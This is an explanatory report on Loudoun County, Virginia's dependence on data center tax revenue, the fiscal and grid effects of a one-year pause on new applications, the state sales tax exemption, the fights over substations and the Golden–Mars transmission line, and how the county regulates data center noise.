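The county has so many data centers, with computers of so many ages, that the total they pay doesn't swing the way one building's payments do. But the total still depends on companies continuing to buy new equipment.

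### Is it 38, 40 or 45 percent?

The county's fiscal 2027 budget forecasts $417 million from the tax on data center land and buildings and $879 million from the tax on their equipment, according to City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute. The total is just under $1.3 billion, with about two-thirds from equipment.

People describe this revenue with several percentages, which mostly measure different things:

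- **45%** is the share of the county's tax revenue, which is nearly $2.9 billion in the fiscal 2027 budget. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a slide deck from a local advocacy group, gives the same share.
- **"Almost half"** is usually a share of property taxes, as in Murph and in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Center Alley has lessons to teach. Is metro Atlanta listening?* (2025). Property taxes make up most of the county's tax revenue, so this is close to the 45% figure.
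- **38%** is the share of the General Fund, the county's main operating account, that Rizer gave in September 2025. The General Fund also takes in money that isn't from local taxes, so the data center share is smaller.
- **40%** is a more recent share of the General Fund, from Planetizen's *Data centers can bring in millions in tax revenue*. The difference from 38% probably reflects a year of growth, or just rounding.

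FOX 5 DC called the 38% a share of the county's "tax base," which is a mistake. The tax base is the value of the property that the county can tax. In 2025 data centers made up $42.3 billion of a $170.5 billion real estate tax base, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County*. That is about a quarter. (The article says almost 23%, but its own figures give 25%.)

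Data centers' share of tax revenue has risen quickly. In fiscal 2023 it was about 30%, or $590 million, according to a claim that the television station WUSA9 checked against the county budget. Loudoun Coalition's *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023) put the share at about 33% for fiscal 2024 and already warned about dependence on data centers. In fiscal 2027 data centers accounted for 69% of the year's increase in local taxes.

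### What the money has done for residents

The clearest effect is on the real estate tax rate, which fell from $1.145 per $100 of assessed value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, according to Planetizen. Over 13 years, the county cut the rate by 48 cents per $100, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. That is about 37% of the old rate. Rizer overstated the cut when he told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it was "48 cents on the dollar," which would be almost half. The rate is around 30% lower than in Fairfax and Alexandria, according to City Journal.

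A homeowner's tax bill can rise even when the tax rate falls. The Board left the rate unchanged in 2026, but the average homeowner's bill was still due to rise by about $141 because homes had gained value. The Board partly offset this by cutting the vehicle tax to $3.09 per $100 of value, with another cut to $2.94 scheduled for 2027.

Data centers also cost the county little to serve, because they bring few commuters and no schoolchildren. The county estimates that it spends about 4 cents on services for every dollar that data centers pay, compared with about 25 cents for typical commercial property. At that rate, the county has about $1.24 billion of the fiscal 2027 revenue left to spend on everyone else, which is more than it spends on everything outside the school system.

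Most of the industry's tax money goes into the same account as other taxes, so it's hard to say exactly which services it pays for. Without it, though, the county would have had to tax residents more or spend less. The fiscal 2027 budget gave the schools the full $105 million increase they asked for, bringing their operating budget to $2.1 billion. It also put $29 million into the county's housing fund, Blue Ridge Leader reports. SWVA Today credits data center money with 32 new schools, including a high school that cost $144 million. Briskman told News From The States that the revenue had helped the county build a $16 million crisis receiving center in two years.

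Supervisors acknowledged this even as they voted for the pause. On November 17 Randall said the county had kept taxes lower "to a very large degree, because of data centers."

### What a 12-month pause could cost

No one has published an estimate of what the pause would cost the county, so the figures here are rough calculations from its budget and the pace of construction.

If the county collects $1.296 billion a year from 51 million square feet of data centers, it gets about $25 per square foot. That floor area includes some unfinished buildings, which contain no computers. Counting only the 43 million square feet that Rizer listed separately from new construction in 2025 raises the figure to about $30.

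The harder part is working out how much floor area the pause will delay. Data center space has recently grown by 3 to 5 million square feet a year, but much of what companies build next already has permission. The Board would also have rejected some of the proposals it is now postponing, and others would have had to wait for electricity anyway. The three cases below all assume that the affected buildings open exactly one year late:

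| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Floor area delayed (square feet)** | 0.5 million | 2 million | 5 million |
| **Yearly tax per square foot** | $25 | $25 | $30 |
| **Revenue lost, once** | $13 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| **Equivalent on the real estate tax rate, for one year** | 0.7 cents | 2.6 cents | 7.9 cents |

The last row assumes that each cent on the real estate tax rate raises about $19 million. That figure comes from the 2025 tax base of $170.5 billion plus the 12% growth that Loudoun Coalition reports for 2026. Each cent adds $80 a year to the tax on a home assessed at $800,000. In the middle case, the owner of that home would pay about $210 more in a single year if the county made up the whole loss through the real estate tax.

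The high case is close to an upper limit for a one-year delay. The county expects data center revenue to grow by 14% in fiscal 2027, or about $160 million, and some of that growth comes from newer computers in old buildings, which the pause doesn't affect. The low case is plausible because the Board had become much less willing to approve large projects before the pause, rejecting Quantum Park's expansion in October, for example. A loss between the low and middle cases seems most likely.

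If the backlog of applications extends the delay to 18 months, the losses would be 50% larger, and the middle case would cost $75 million, or about 4 cents.

The county would lose tax revenue from computers several years after a pause began. Suppose that, without a pause, the Board would have approved a data center in March 2027. The company would have needed most of that year to get its site plan and permits. If building the data center and installing the computers then took two years, the company would first have paid tax on the computers in 2030. A one-year delay would push that to 2031. The county would lose some real estate tax a little earlier, since a half-finished building already has some value.

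Nearby Stafford County expects a similar lag. In April 2026, its supervisors reviewed a forecast that five campuses they had already approved would produce net gains of tens of millions of dollars a year by the mid-2030s, according to Potomac Local's *Stafford Supervisors Review Data Center Revenue Forecast* (2026).

The pause should have almost no effect on Loudoun's budgets for the next two or three years, so the supervisors elected in November 2027 will have to deal with most of the loss.

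Some of the loss could come sooner because the pause also delays most substations, and a finished building without power has no working servers to tax. If 2 million square feet of otherwise finished buildings had to wait a year for a substation, the county would lose about $34 million in equipment tax, possibly as early as 2028. But some of those buildings would probably have had to wait for power lines anyway, and the Board can make exceptions for grid reliability.

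A company that gives up and builds elsewhere would cost the county much more than one that waits. Each million square feet that Loudoun lost permanently would cost it about $25 million a year, or 1.3 cents on the tax rate. Other uses of the land could also bring in tax, but Rizer estimates that data centers have three times the taxable value per square foot of the next most valuable use.

The county could also recover the money by raising the tax on computers. Prince William County raised its rate from $4.15 to $4.50 in 2026, according to Planetizen. If Loudoun did the same, it would collect about $74 million more a year from data centers, more than enough to cover the loss in the middle case. But a higher rate on top of a pause would give companies another reason to consider other locations.

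### Forecasts that have missed before

The county has already had a loss of about this size. Around 2021, it expected the equipment in its data centers to be worth $11.2 billion, but the actual value was $10.1 billion. Tax revenue fell $60 million short, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Loudoun County budget hit by data center $60m tax revenue shortfall*. At a tax rate near today's, the $1.1 billion difference in value explains only about $46 million of that, so the total probably includes other losses. Staff thought chip shortages and other supply problems during the pandemic might be responsible.

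The shortfall was less than 3% of General Fund revenue, according to Bacon's Rebellion's *Loudoun’s Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs*. It was manageable but came as a surprise in the middle of a budget. A loss from the pause would be easier to handle because the county has several years to prepare for it.

Revenue forecasts have also been too low. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* describes an overestimate one year, mainly because grid problems slowed equipment upgrades, and an underestimate the next.

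The longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Around fiscal 2021, county staff projected that the equipment tax alone would bring in about $1.37 billion by fiscal 2026, with a downside case of $1.06 billion, according to the technology trade group NetChoice. The county now expects $879 million in fiscal 2027, about $180 million below the downside case for the previous year, despite an AI boom. Any estimate of what the pause will cost in 2030, including the one above, deserves some skepticism for the same reason.

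The county has put several limits on how it uses the money:

- In 2023 the Board created a Revenue Stabilization Fund, with a goal of holding 10% of yearly data center taxes in reserve. It had $80 million through fiscal 2025, and the next budget proposed adding $47.7 million, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The total would cover the middle case more than twice over.
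- The county has started using what officials call "excess" data center revenue to pay for construction projects that it would otherwise borrow for. Local taxes will provide $1.25 billion of its capital program for fiscal 2027 to 2032, up from $903 million in the program two years earlier, according to Loudoun Coalition.
- It has also set targets for slowing the growth of its operating spending over the next few years.

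Spending the money on construction is safer than spending it on salaries, because the county can postpone a library more easily than it can lay off teachers. The county also has about $1.4 billion in total reserves, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports.

### Does the county rely on data centers too much?

Briskman told News From The States that Loudoun had "become fiscally over reliant on data centers" and needed to diversify its economy. Without data centers, the county would have to more than double its real estate tax rate, from 80.5 cents to about $1.74, to collect the same amount from everyone else.

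The county could lose revenue if companies slowed their purchases of computers. Suppose the county's data center computers are spread evenly across the first five years of the tax schedule, and companies buy no new ones for a year. The computers' taxable value would fall by about a third, and the county would lose about $300 million. If companies bought half as many as usual, the loss would be around $150 million, about the same as the high estimate for the pause. The county has no control over these purchases, which depend on the fortunes of a few very large technology companies.

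The pause does little to reduce this risk. It doesn't bring in other kinds of business, and the existing data centers will still supply close to half the county's tax revenue when it ends. Their share could rise during the pause as operators install more expensive chips and companies finish buildings that are already approved. The pause gives the county a chance to decide whether to use the remaining sites for something else, but any other use would probably bring in less money. Loudoun Coalition is open about this trade-off and wants the county to return to revenue growth led by homeowners, which means homeowners would cover more of the increase in spending.

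The industry instead argues that a county dependent on data center revenue shouldn't put it at risk. The Data Center Coalition warned that the pause would disrupt investment and harm employment. The Loudoun Chamber, the local chamber of commerce, had earlier made a similar case against restrictions in its *Talking Points*, predicting less money for schools and roads, lost jobs, and damage to the county's reputation among investors in every industry.

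The warning about investment is reasonable if companies expect the pause to become permanent or the new standards to be unworkable. A one-year delay matters less to an industry that buys land years before it builds. Companies also can't easily move the tens of billions of dollars in buildings and equipment they already have in Loudoun.

### How many jobs are at stake

Data centers employ few people for their size. City Journal cites an estimate of about 50 employees for an average completed facility. For the roughly 200 operating facilities, that comes to about 10,000 permanent jobs.

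The Loudoun Chamber says the industry was responsible for 22,883 jobs in the county in 2021, but only 4,000 of those were directly for data centers. Another 6,686 were in construction, and the industry "supported" the other 12,197, a category that usually includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their pay. The 4,000 direct jobs in 2021 are roughly consistent with about 10,000 now, because floor area has more than doubled since 2020.

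Statewide counts vary even more. The Virginia legislature's audit commission found 74,000 jobs in its 2024 report, according to a summary by the Minnesota House. Tony Howard, the head of the Loudoun chamber, cites a 2026 industry report that gives more than 112,000. The industry may have grown between the two reports, but both totals depend heavily on how many indirect jobs they include.

In the middle case, the pause would delay about ten average-sized buildings and around 500 permanent jobs by a year. Construction workers have more to lose, because their jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new buildings. Don Slaiman, an organizer for the electrical workers' union, told City Journal that data centers were creating "six-figure blue-collar jobs" in Northern Virginia. Projects that already have permission should keep these workers busy during the pause. A gap in work is more likely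 around 2028, when companies would have started the buildings that the Board is postponing.

### The state sales tax exemption

The county collects taxes on data centers, but the state pays for the main incentive that attracts them, a tax exemption. The exemption saves qualifying operators 5.3% of the price of their equipment, according to Compute Law Blog's *Virginia property and equipment tax for AI data centers*.

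For the sample building, the company would save about $13 million in sales tax each time it bought $250 million of computers. The county would collect about $25 million in real estate and equipment tax over the following five years. It would give up only the small amount of property tax it would have collected if the sales tax had raised the computers' original cost.

This explains why Loudoun supported extending the exemption in its 2026 legislative program, as the Piedmont Environmental Council points out. Residents elsewhere in Virginia bear part of the cost and get much less of the local tax revenue. During the 2026 budget debate, state senator Creigh Deeds argued that localities that wanted data centers would "have to incentivize them" themselves, SWVA Today reported. If Loudoun had to match the exemption for the sample building, it would give up more than half of its five-year revenue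 from that building.

Loudoun Democrats' *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* puts the exemption's cost at roughly $1.6 billion for fiscal 2025, which is lower than the $1.9 billion figure for 2025. The lower figure covers revenue lost to the state, and the higher one may include the local share of the sales tax. The local party wanted to end the exemption, but the county government wanted to extend it.

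The best argument for keeping the exemption is a 2019 finding by the state's audit commission, quoted in SDI Alliance's *Loudon Tax Incentives*, that 90% of the investment by companies receiving it would not have come to Virginia without it. If that is still true, the state would never have collected most of the $1.9 billion. But the finding predates the AI boom. Companies now compete for sites with enough electricity, so a tax break may matter less to them than it did in 2019. On the other hand, equipment has become so expensive that the exemption is worth much more per building.

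After months of stalled negotiations, legislators and Governor Spanberger compromised in the 2026 budget by keeping the exemption but taxing data centers 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use. The state expects the tax to raise up to $600 million a year, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. That is roughly a third of what the exemption saves the industry. If the sample building used an average of 20 megawatts, it would pay about $1.9 million a year.

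Data centers in Loudoun and Prince William will pay much of the new electricity tax, but the money goes to the state, which plans to spend some of it in Arlington, Alexandria and Fairfax. Spanberger said the tax would ensure that the industry "pays its fair share." Howard called it a "troubling message" to employers thinking of investing in Virginia. Unlike the pause, the tax also applies to data centers already running.

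## Substations, power lines and the supply of electricity

Loudoun can refuse a substation but not a transmission line, because the state decides where the lines go. Every large data center on the grid depends on both, so the county can keep a new one from getting grid power by refusing its substation. The moratorium uses this authority for a year. It will probably delay fewer data centers than the number of substation applications suggests, because Dominion has been short of transmission lines in eastern Loudoun since 2022 and does not expect to finish the main new ones until mid-2028.

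### From the power plant to the server hall

Electricity leaves a power plant at high voltage, which reduces the energy lost on the way. Transmission lines carry it to a substation near the customer, where transformers lower the voltage. Equipment at the data center lowers the voltage again before the electricity reaches the computers. In Virginia, transmission lines most commonly run at 230 kilovolts (kV) and local distribution lines at 34.5 kV or less, according to figures cited in *BASF Corporation v. State Corporation Commission* (Millette, 2015), a Supreme Court of Virginia ruling. The largest new lines in Loudoun run at 500 kV.

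| Step | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Power plant | State Corporation Commission |
| High-voltage transmission line | State Corporation Commission |
| Substation | The Board, often in addition to the State Corporation Commission |
| Data center | The Board for a special exception, then county staff for the site plan and building permits |

The Code of Virginia's *Certificate of convenience and necessity required for acquisition, etc., of new facilities* requires a utility to get a certificate from the State Corporation Commission before it builds anything beyond ordinary extensions of its system. In November 2025, for example, the commission's *Final Order* (2025) approved a 944-megawatt plant in Chesterfield County that Dominion had proposed that March. Loudoun's demand for electricity has been growing by about the plant's capacity every year and a half.

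The county gets electricity from plants inside and outside Virginia through a regional grid operated by PJM Interconnection, which serves 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM also models whether the network can carry the demand it expects. If the model shows overloads that would break national reliability standards, Dominion has to fix them, often by building a line. The utility may already have a deadline when a county learns of the line's route.

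### Why the Board controls substations

Under state law, a transmission line that the commission approves automatically satisfies local zoning. In 2012 Dominion applied to build a 500 kV line across the James River and a switching station in James City County. The commission treated the station as part of the line, so the county's zoning would not have applied to the station.

The Supreme Court of Virginia reversed that part of the decision, 4–3. Justice Millette, writing for the majority, reasoned that an ordinary reader would take "transmission line" to mean the wires and their supporting structures. A line crosses so much land that following every local zoning ordinance would be onerous. A station is more intrusive, so it was reasonable to leave it to local zoning. The court added that the legislature could easily have exempted substations.

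The three dissenting justices warned that a utility could win approval for a line and then be unable to use it because a locality refused the station. Loudoun has roughly that power over Dominion.

The General Assembly narrowed the ruling in 2017, but only for 138 kV lines and their substations. VACo, the association of Virginia's counties, opposed the change and pointed out that Dominion uses 115, 230 and 500 kV lines. During that debate, Utility Dive reported that no Virginia locality had ever rejected the equipment needed for a 138 kV line. The Board rejected the Tech Park at Dulles substation on September 15, 2026. That gives utilities a better argument for a wider exemption, and the legislature could take away the county's control if the county uses it too freely.

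The Golden Substation was part of the same state case as the Aspen–Golden transmission line, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Transmission Line Projects*, but Dominion still needed the Board's approval for it. On September 1, 2026, the Board voted 5–4 to postpone its decision until December because Koran Saines, the supervisor for Sterling, wanted a better design. It moved the vote up to November 5 after Dominion and Vantage reached an understanding to connect Vantage's campus in about two years instead of in 2040. Saines called this "something I cannot ignore," All Virginia News reported. The Board eventually approved the substation.

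The delay may have given Dominion a reason to look harder for a solution, though the company might have offered one anyway. Opponents questioned whether the benefits tied to Vantage were documented well enough. They also worried that approving the substation would weaken the county's legal challenge to the next line that would connect to it.

### Why it has little say over lines

The county tried to influence the Aspen–Golden line but failed. Dominion wanted to run the nine-mile line partly beside Route 7, past homes in Lansdowne, on steel poles up to 195 feet tall. The county hired engineers to design a version with three miles underground. They estimated it would cost $1.112 billion, $423 million more than Dominion's version.

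The State Corporation Commission approved the overhead line, and the county appealed. On February 19, 2026, the Supreme Court of Virginia ruled against the county. Chafin (2026) explained in *Lansdowne Conservancy v. State Corporation Commission* that the commission must determine that a line is needed, check the utility's modeling, and choose a route that limits harm as far as reasonably practicable. If a county asks, the commission must also consider the county's comprehensive plan and the option of burying the line, though to "consider" them means only to think about them with some care.

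The hearing examiner had found that nobody in the United States had put a project of this scope underground. Shallow, hard rock would slow the work, and Dominion needed the line by June 2028. These were good reasons to doubt the county's design, but Dominion had applied only about four years before its own deadline, which made any slower alternative look impractical from the start. A county that wants a line underground probably has to make its case before the utility applies.

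The Board has even less influence over Valley North, a proposed 765 kV line through western Loudoun. On September 15, 2026, the Board passed a resolution opposing the project in its current form, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun Officials Meet on Proposed Transmission Line Route* (2026). The company behind the line would not commit to burying it, and the State Corporation Commission makes the decision.

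### How fast demand has grown

The county's electricity demand rose from 1 gigawatt in 2018 to 5.33 gigawatts in 2025, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council. It grew by an average of 27% a year, doubling about every three years. Data centers account for most of the growth.

Demand will reach about 7.2 gigawatts in 2028 if it keeps rising by the same number of gigawatts each year, or almost 11 gigawatts if it keeps rising by 27% a year. The lower figure is more plausible because Dominion can't connect customers faster than it builds lines.

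PJM projected that without the Aspen–Golden line, 21 lines or other pieces of equipment would exceed their capacity in the summer of 2028. The State Corporation Commission's staff checked PJM's model and agreed.

Companies have asked for far more power than they use now. *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (News From The States, 2026) reports that Dominion's 2024 long-range plan listed 203 transmission projects in its connection pipeline. Some of the data centers behind those requests may never open, because a developer can request power at several sites and build on only one. But Vantage's original date of 2040 shows how long the wait had become.

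### The shortage that began in 2022

In August 2022 Dominion told data center companies near Ashburn that it could not deliver power to some new buildings on time. It needed two new 500 kV lines, which would take until 2026 to complete. GlobeSt reported that developers were stunned because Dominion had assured them it could supply their projects.

Turner told Murph that Dominion was also surprised. PJM had told Dominion that the utility had underestimated how much infrastructure it needed. This may be partly because individual data centers were getting larger. Companies were asking for 60 megawatts or more for a single building, twice the earlier standard. Ten planned projects in Northern Virginia would have needed 1.5 gigawatts, at a time when the region's existing data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

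Eastern Loudoun was short of transmission capacity, not generation. Dominion said other parts of Northern Virginia were unaffected. In 2023 it said it needed four new overhead lines to relieve the shortage, and Turner now counts seven lines under way in the county.

The shortage has lasted beyond the original 2026 target. Dominion's main solution is a loop of three 500 kV lines around Data Center Alley: Wishing Star–Mars, Aspen–Golden and Golden–Mars. Dominion wants to finish the last two by June 2028, almost six years after its warning. Its new date for Vantage is a few months later, and the two dates may be related.

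### The Golden–Mars line

The Golden–Mars project would complete the loop, running eight to nine miles from the Golden substation, near Route 28, to the Mars substation, west of Dulles International Airport. Dominion announced it in June 2024. In January 2025, the Board endorsed an overhead path called Route 4 but asked Dominion to bury any section within 500 feet of a home or school, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Golden to Mars Project Timeline*.

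Dominion had been considering underground routes. It dropped all of them about a month before it applied to the State Corporation Commission, said Bryan Turner, a lawyer for residents of Loudoun Valley Estates in Ashburn. One of those residents, Vicky Hu, told Murph that she had not paid much attention to the project because she understood that the lines would be underground.

The county's school board had more power over the route than the Board did, because it owned some of the land. A utility can go to court to take an easement across private property, but the school board can refuse one because school land already serves a public purpose. On March 25, 2025, three days before Dominion applied, the school board opposed Dominion's preferred Route 3 and any other overhead line on its property. In May, Dominion proposed Route 3A, which avoided school land by crossing backyards in Loudoun Valley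 Estates and put 182 homes within 500 feet of the line.

On April 9, 2026, the commission approved the project as an overhead line. Dominion estimated the cost at $513 million, while burying part of the line could have cost up to $1.5 billion, according to News From The States' *SCC approves Loudoun transmission line, nixes undergrounding; final route to be determined* (2026). The commission also found that burial would add years and that no site was available where the line could go underground. Legislators had just passed bills for a pilot program to bury four lines and share the extra cost with localities, but the commission would not apply them to this case.

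The commission preferred Route 4, which had no homes within 100 feet of its center line. But Route 4 crossed school property, and the school board did not consent. In June the school board and the county asked for an extension until about August 13. The county withdrew from the request a day later.

On June 29 the commission approved Route 3A, although it had called that route inferior to Route 4 "by almost every objective measure," according to Blue Ridge Leader's *SCC Approves Route 3A for Golden-Mars Transmission Line Project*. The commission concluded that further delay would put reliable electric service at risk.

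The school board wanted the line buried, but it could only keep the line off its own land. After the commission ruled out burial, the board's refusal of Route 4 helped the two nearby schools but hurt homeowners.

The homeowners also tried to block the line by transferring land to the schools. On June 23, Loudoun Valley Estates donated about 12.7 acres to the school board, which then adopted a policy against most new transmission lines on its property. Murph writes that Route 3A now appears closed too, which suggests that the line would have to cross the donated land.

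On July 16 the school board and the homeowners association asked the commission to reconsider. It refused on July 20 (WTOP News, *Dominion’s ‘Golden to Mars’ project in Loudoun could reach Va. Supreme Court*, 2026). *Battle over Loudoun County power lines heads to Virginia Supreme Court* (Ramirez, 2026) reported that local officials and a homeowners association appealed to the Supreme Court of Virginia in late October. Hu has also filed an appeal.

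Any argument that the commission should have buried the line will be hard to win, because the same court rejected a similar argument in the Aspen–Golden case eight months earlier. The donated land raises a newer question, so it may give the opponents a better chance. If they lose and Hu still refuses to sell an easement, Dominion would have to take one through the county's circuit court and compensate her for the lost property value.

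Congressman Suhas Subramanyam has proposed three other routes, along Route 606 or west of the airport's runways. Some would cross land belonging to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Subramanyam wrote that the agency's head had no technical objection to a route there (Heckt, 2026, *Subramanyam questions Loudoun transmission line route process*). These routes could spare many homes, but a new review would make the June 2028 deadline even harder to meet. Dominion has said missing the deadline could damage equipment and lead to violations from PJM.

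### Who pays for new lines

Dominion recovers the cost of transmission lines and substations from its customers through a charge called Rider T1. Each class of customer pays a share that depends largely on how much power it uses when demand on the system is highest. Households may therefore pay for part of a line that Dominion builds mainly because of data centers.

On July 31, 2026, the State Corporation Commission approved a new formula that shifts more of the cost to large users. A typical household's monthly bill will rise by 94 cents instead of the $2.90 that Dominion first proposed, according to Utility Dive.

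The commission also told Dominion to write a policy that makes large new users pay directly for the lines and substations that connect them to the grid. The policy will apply only to equipment that Dominion would not have needed without that customer, and only to future connections, as TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links* explains.

The Apollo–Twin Creeks project in Loudoun, which consists of several substations and a set of lines less than two miles long, will serve three data center customers. Such customers might have to pay directly for at least part of a similar project in the future. Golden–Mars, also in Loudoun, strengthens the wider network, so data centers probably would not have to pay directly for a future line of that kind, even if they created most of the need for it. The commission acknowledged that its approach might miss some upgrades that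 large customers appear to cause, and it left open the possibility of charging them for such projects later.

Amazon and Google wanted the payments to be voluntary. Amazon argued that developers should be able to pay for their own infrastructure in return for a faster connection, according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. Voluntary payments might get some lines built sooner, but a company in no hurry could leave everyone else to pay. Dominion and the technology companies also asked the commission to wait and see how another new set of rules worked.

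The new policy was not final when the commission issued its order. In September, DiGangi (2026) reported in *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision* that Dominion had until late October to propose the details and Microsoft had until November to appeal.

### Power plants and household bills

The other rules take effect on January 1, 2027, when customers that need 25 megawatts or more will move into a new rate class, GS-5. They must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and at least 60% of the generation capacity, according to the Virginian Review. They must also sign 14-year contracts, according to Citizen Portal's *State Corporation Commission orders new GS‑5 rate class for large data‑center customers*, a summary of testimony by a commission official.

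A data center that contracts for 100 megawatts but uses only 40 would pay for lines as if it used 85 megawatts and for power plants as if it used 60. Without these minimums, other customers could have to pay for capacity that Dominion built but the data center never used.

The minimums leave open who should pay when data centers raise the price of power for everyone. Dominion buys some of its generating capacity in PJM's auctions. According to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026), legislators considered Senate Bill 253 in early 2026, which would have directed Dominion to propose charging the GS-5 class the whole net cost of those purchases. Murph reports that the legislature passed a bill letting the commission decide whether to shift more energy costs onto data centers. That bill may be a version of Senate Bill 253.

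Household bills are rising for other reasons too. The commission's November 2025 rate decision added about $11.24 a month to a typical bill in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027, according to Particle.news' *Virginia Regulators Cut Dominion Rate Hike, Create New Class for Data‑Center Users*. Together, the increases come to about $163 a year. Not all of this is due to data centers, because the decision covered Dominion's general costs. The 94-cent increase more closely measures what households pay for new transmission, but it includes lines that Dominion would have needed anyway and covers only one year's change.

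The pause will probably have little effect on these bills. Dominion can keep building the lines that the commission has approved, and customers will pay for them whether or not Loudoun accepts new applications.

### What pausing substations does

The pause delays only substations that still need the Board's approval. Existing data centers can keep increasing their power use, up to the limits of their equipment and contracts.

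How much the pause delays everyone else depends on when Dominion could have supplied them. Suppose a company needs 18 months to build a substation after the Board approves it. Without the pause, it gets approval in March 2027 and finishes in September 2028, soon after the loop is due. With the pause and the backlog, it gets approval in January 2028 and finishes in July 2029, ten months later. But if Dominion had already told the company to expect no power until 2031, the pause would not delay it.

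Companies are most likely to lose time if their exempted data centers are close to completion and have a realistic date for grid power. Most proposals still at an early stage may wait as long for transmission as for the Board to act.

The pause is unlikely to make the grid less reliable, as long as the Board uses its exception sensibly. A substation for a new data center brings new demand, so delaying one usually reduces the strain on nearby lines. The danger is delaying a substation that other customers also need. The Board approved Golden, the most important known case, before it adopted the pause. But the Golden–Mars project also includes work at the Mars, Prentice Drive, Sojourner and Shellhorn substations. If any of that work still needs a special exception, the Board should treat it as a reliability project, since the loop can't relieve the shortage until its substations can handle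 the power.

Some companies might respond by generating their own electricity, as Vantage did with gas turbines in Sterling. But Vantage faced waiting many years for grid power, and an extra year's wait is a much weaker reason to buy or rent a power plant. A company also can't use turbines to get around the pause if its data center still needs a special exception.

The risk of on-site generation is greater for a finished building that is full of expensive AI chips but has no substation. Leaving the chips idle could cost the owner so much that even a year of on-site power would be worth paying for. The Board could reduce the risk by also exempting substations that would replace on-site generators or make them unnecessary.

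## Noise, air, water and the standards being rewritten

Phase 2 could prevent many of the problems residents describe, but mostly at future data centers. The county plans to apply the new standards through special exceptions, which existing data centers usually don't need unless their owners want to expand or rebuild. Noise is the hardest problem to regulate, because neighbors can hear a low hum indoors that barely registers under the county's decibel limit.

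### What the neighbors hear

Cooling equipment is usually the most constant source of noise. Fans on the roof or beside the building blow out hot air day and night, and they run harder in summer. Cooling systems often cause complaints when companies build data centers close to homes, according to E&E News' *One obstacle for Trump's AI power pledge*.

Substations also hum. Fairfax County's *Noise Report* explains that vibrations in a transformer pass through its structure and produce a low-frequency sound. The transformer's fans whir under heavy load, and the part that adjusts its voltage makes brief, sudden noises. Applications to build substations in Fairfax typically list transformer noise at 55 to 75 decibels.

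Diesel generators can be very loud, but most run only for tests and power failures. Gas turbines are rare in Loudoun. The Piedmont Environmental Council describes Vantage VA2 in Sterling as the county's only data center with on-site power, and E&E News reports that people can hear its turbines whine at homes half a mile away.

### How a hum can pass a decibel limit

Decibels measure sound on a logarithmic scale. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Doubling the sound energy adds only 3 decibels, so if two data centers each produce 55 decibels at the same house, together they produce 58.

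Loudoun limits industrial noise to 55 decibels at residential property lines, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects. The county measures in A-weighted decibels (dBA), which News From The States says follow the ear's response to quiet sounds. Because people hear low notes poorly, the scale subtracts about 39 decibels at 31.5 hertz, a little above the lowest note on a piano.

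The subtraction is reasonable for a mixture of everyday sounds but works badly for a steady low tone, which passes through walls easily and can stand out in a quiet bedroom.

In neighboring Prince William County, Nelson Acoustical (2025) measured a continuous 55-hertz tone that averaged about 51 decibels outdoors. A typical house would reduce it by about 12 decibels, to 39. That equals only 14 dBA, but the consultants still thought people could probably hear it indoors.

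By that conversion, A-weighting removes about 25 decibels at 55 hertz, so the tone would measure about 26 dBA outdoors. To break a 55 dBA limit by itself, the tone would have to reach 80 decibels, which would take nearly 800 times as much sound energy.

Nelson Acoustical treated data centers as a possible but unproven source of the low-frequency noise and estimated that they added 2 to 4 decibels to the traffic noise. The levels were too low for people to feel as vibration. The measurements therefore can't establish how bad the hum is in Loudoun, but they show that a resident can hear a data center that easily meets the limit.

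Cleanview counted a dozen complaints about VA2 in 2026, none of which led the county to find a violation, and News From The States reports that the county has never issued a noise violation against the campus. Because the noise limit is set in dBA, that record is weak evidence that the complaints are unfounded.

### Which noise rules would help

Loudoun could lower its noise limit. The city of Manassas cut its limits by 5 decibels after two years of studies and stopped exempting commercial and industrial cooling equipment, according to Prince William County's review of local rules (2025). ACCG's *15 Best Practices for Communities Considering Data Centers* (2026), a sheet from a conference of Georgia's county association, includes a limit of 50 decibels and refers readers to Loudoun's website. A 5-decibel cut would remove about two-thirds of the permitted sound energy. But if the county kept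 measuring in dBA, the 55-hertz tone from Prince William would still be well below the limit.

C-weighted decibels, or dBC, discount low frequencies much less than dBA does. ACCG recommends measuring in both dBA and dBC before and after construction. But a dBC reading combines all frequencies, so trucks on a nearby road can raise it too.

A more precise approach is to set a separate limit for each octave band, a range of frequencies in which the highest is twice the lowest. A loud hum can then break the limit even when the overall reading is low. In 2022 the town of Warrenton required Amazon to reduce the octave-band levels of a planned data center. It also asked for a sound test a month after the data center opened, because a noise study done before construction is only a prediction.

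Loudoun staff have argued against regulating tonal noise, warning in a report quoted by News From The States that it could put the county "at a competitive disadvantage" in attracting businesses such as data centers. That argument was stronger when Loudoun was trying to fill empty land. Now that the county has paused applications, losing a few companies that object to a noise limit would do it little harm.

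The county's legal authority is a more serious concern. According to Compute Law Blog, the state legislature's audit commission recommended that lawmakers expressly authorize localities to limit low-frequency noise from data centers, separate from their existing noise ordinances. Under the Dillon Rule, a county that acts without clear authority risks losing in court. The Board would probably be safer making a low-frequency limit a condition of each special exception, but that would cover only new projects.

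### The Vantage VA2 data center

VA2 is on Glenn Drive in Sterling, about 200 yards from the home where Greg Pirio has lived for 14 years. In 2022, Vantage enlarged its plan for the site from 354,502 to 803,085 square feet, and the county later approved the larger building.

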